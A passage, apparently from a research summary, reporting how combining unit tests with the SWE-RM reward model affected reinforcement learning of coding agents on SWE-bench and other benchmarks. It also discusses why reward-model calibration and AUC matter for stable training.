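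The policy trained with the combined reward solved 54.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, compared with 51.8 per cent for the policy trained with tests alone, a difference of 15 problems out of 500. The combined-reward policy also did better on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
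| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on these benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it led to faster progress early in training but weaker results later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in its scores.

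The reward model in the last row was about as good as SWE-RM at selection. In an earlier experiment, the team compared two small reward models that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training progressed steadily with rewards from one model, whereas it collapsed with rewards from the other. The model that led to steady progress had an AUC 0.095 higher and was about three times better *calibrated*, meaning that its scores were closer to the actual share of successful patches. A model is poorly calibrated if, for example, the patches it scores at 0.9 succeed only 60 per cent of the time.

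Shum and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs both a high AUC and good calibration. Their experiment can't separate the two effects, because the better reward model had both a higher AUC and better calibration. They also calculate both measures over pooled attempts at all 500 problems, while their training algorithm, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. A reward model that scores every attempt at a problem 0.3 too high is badly calibrated, but subtracting the group mean removes that error. The collapse more likely came from errors that differ between attempts at the same problem.
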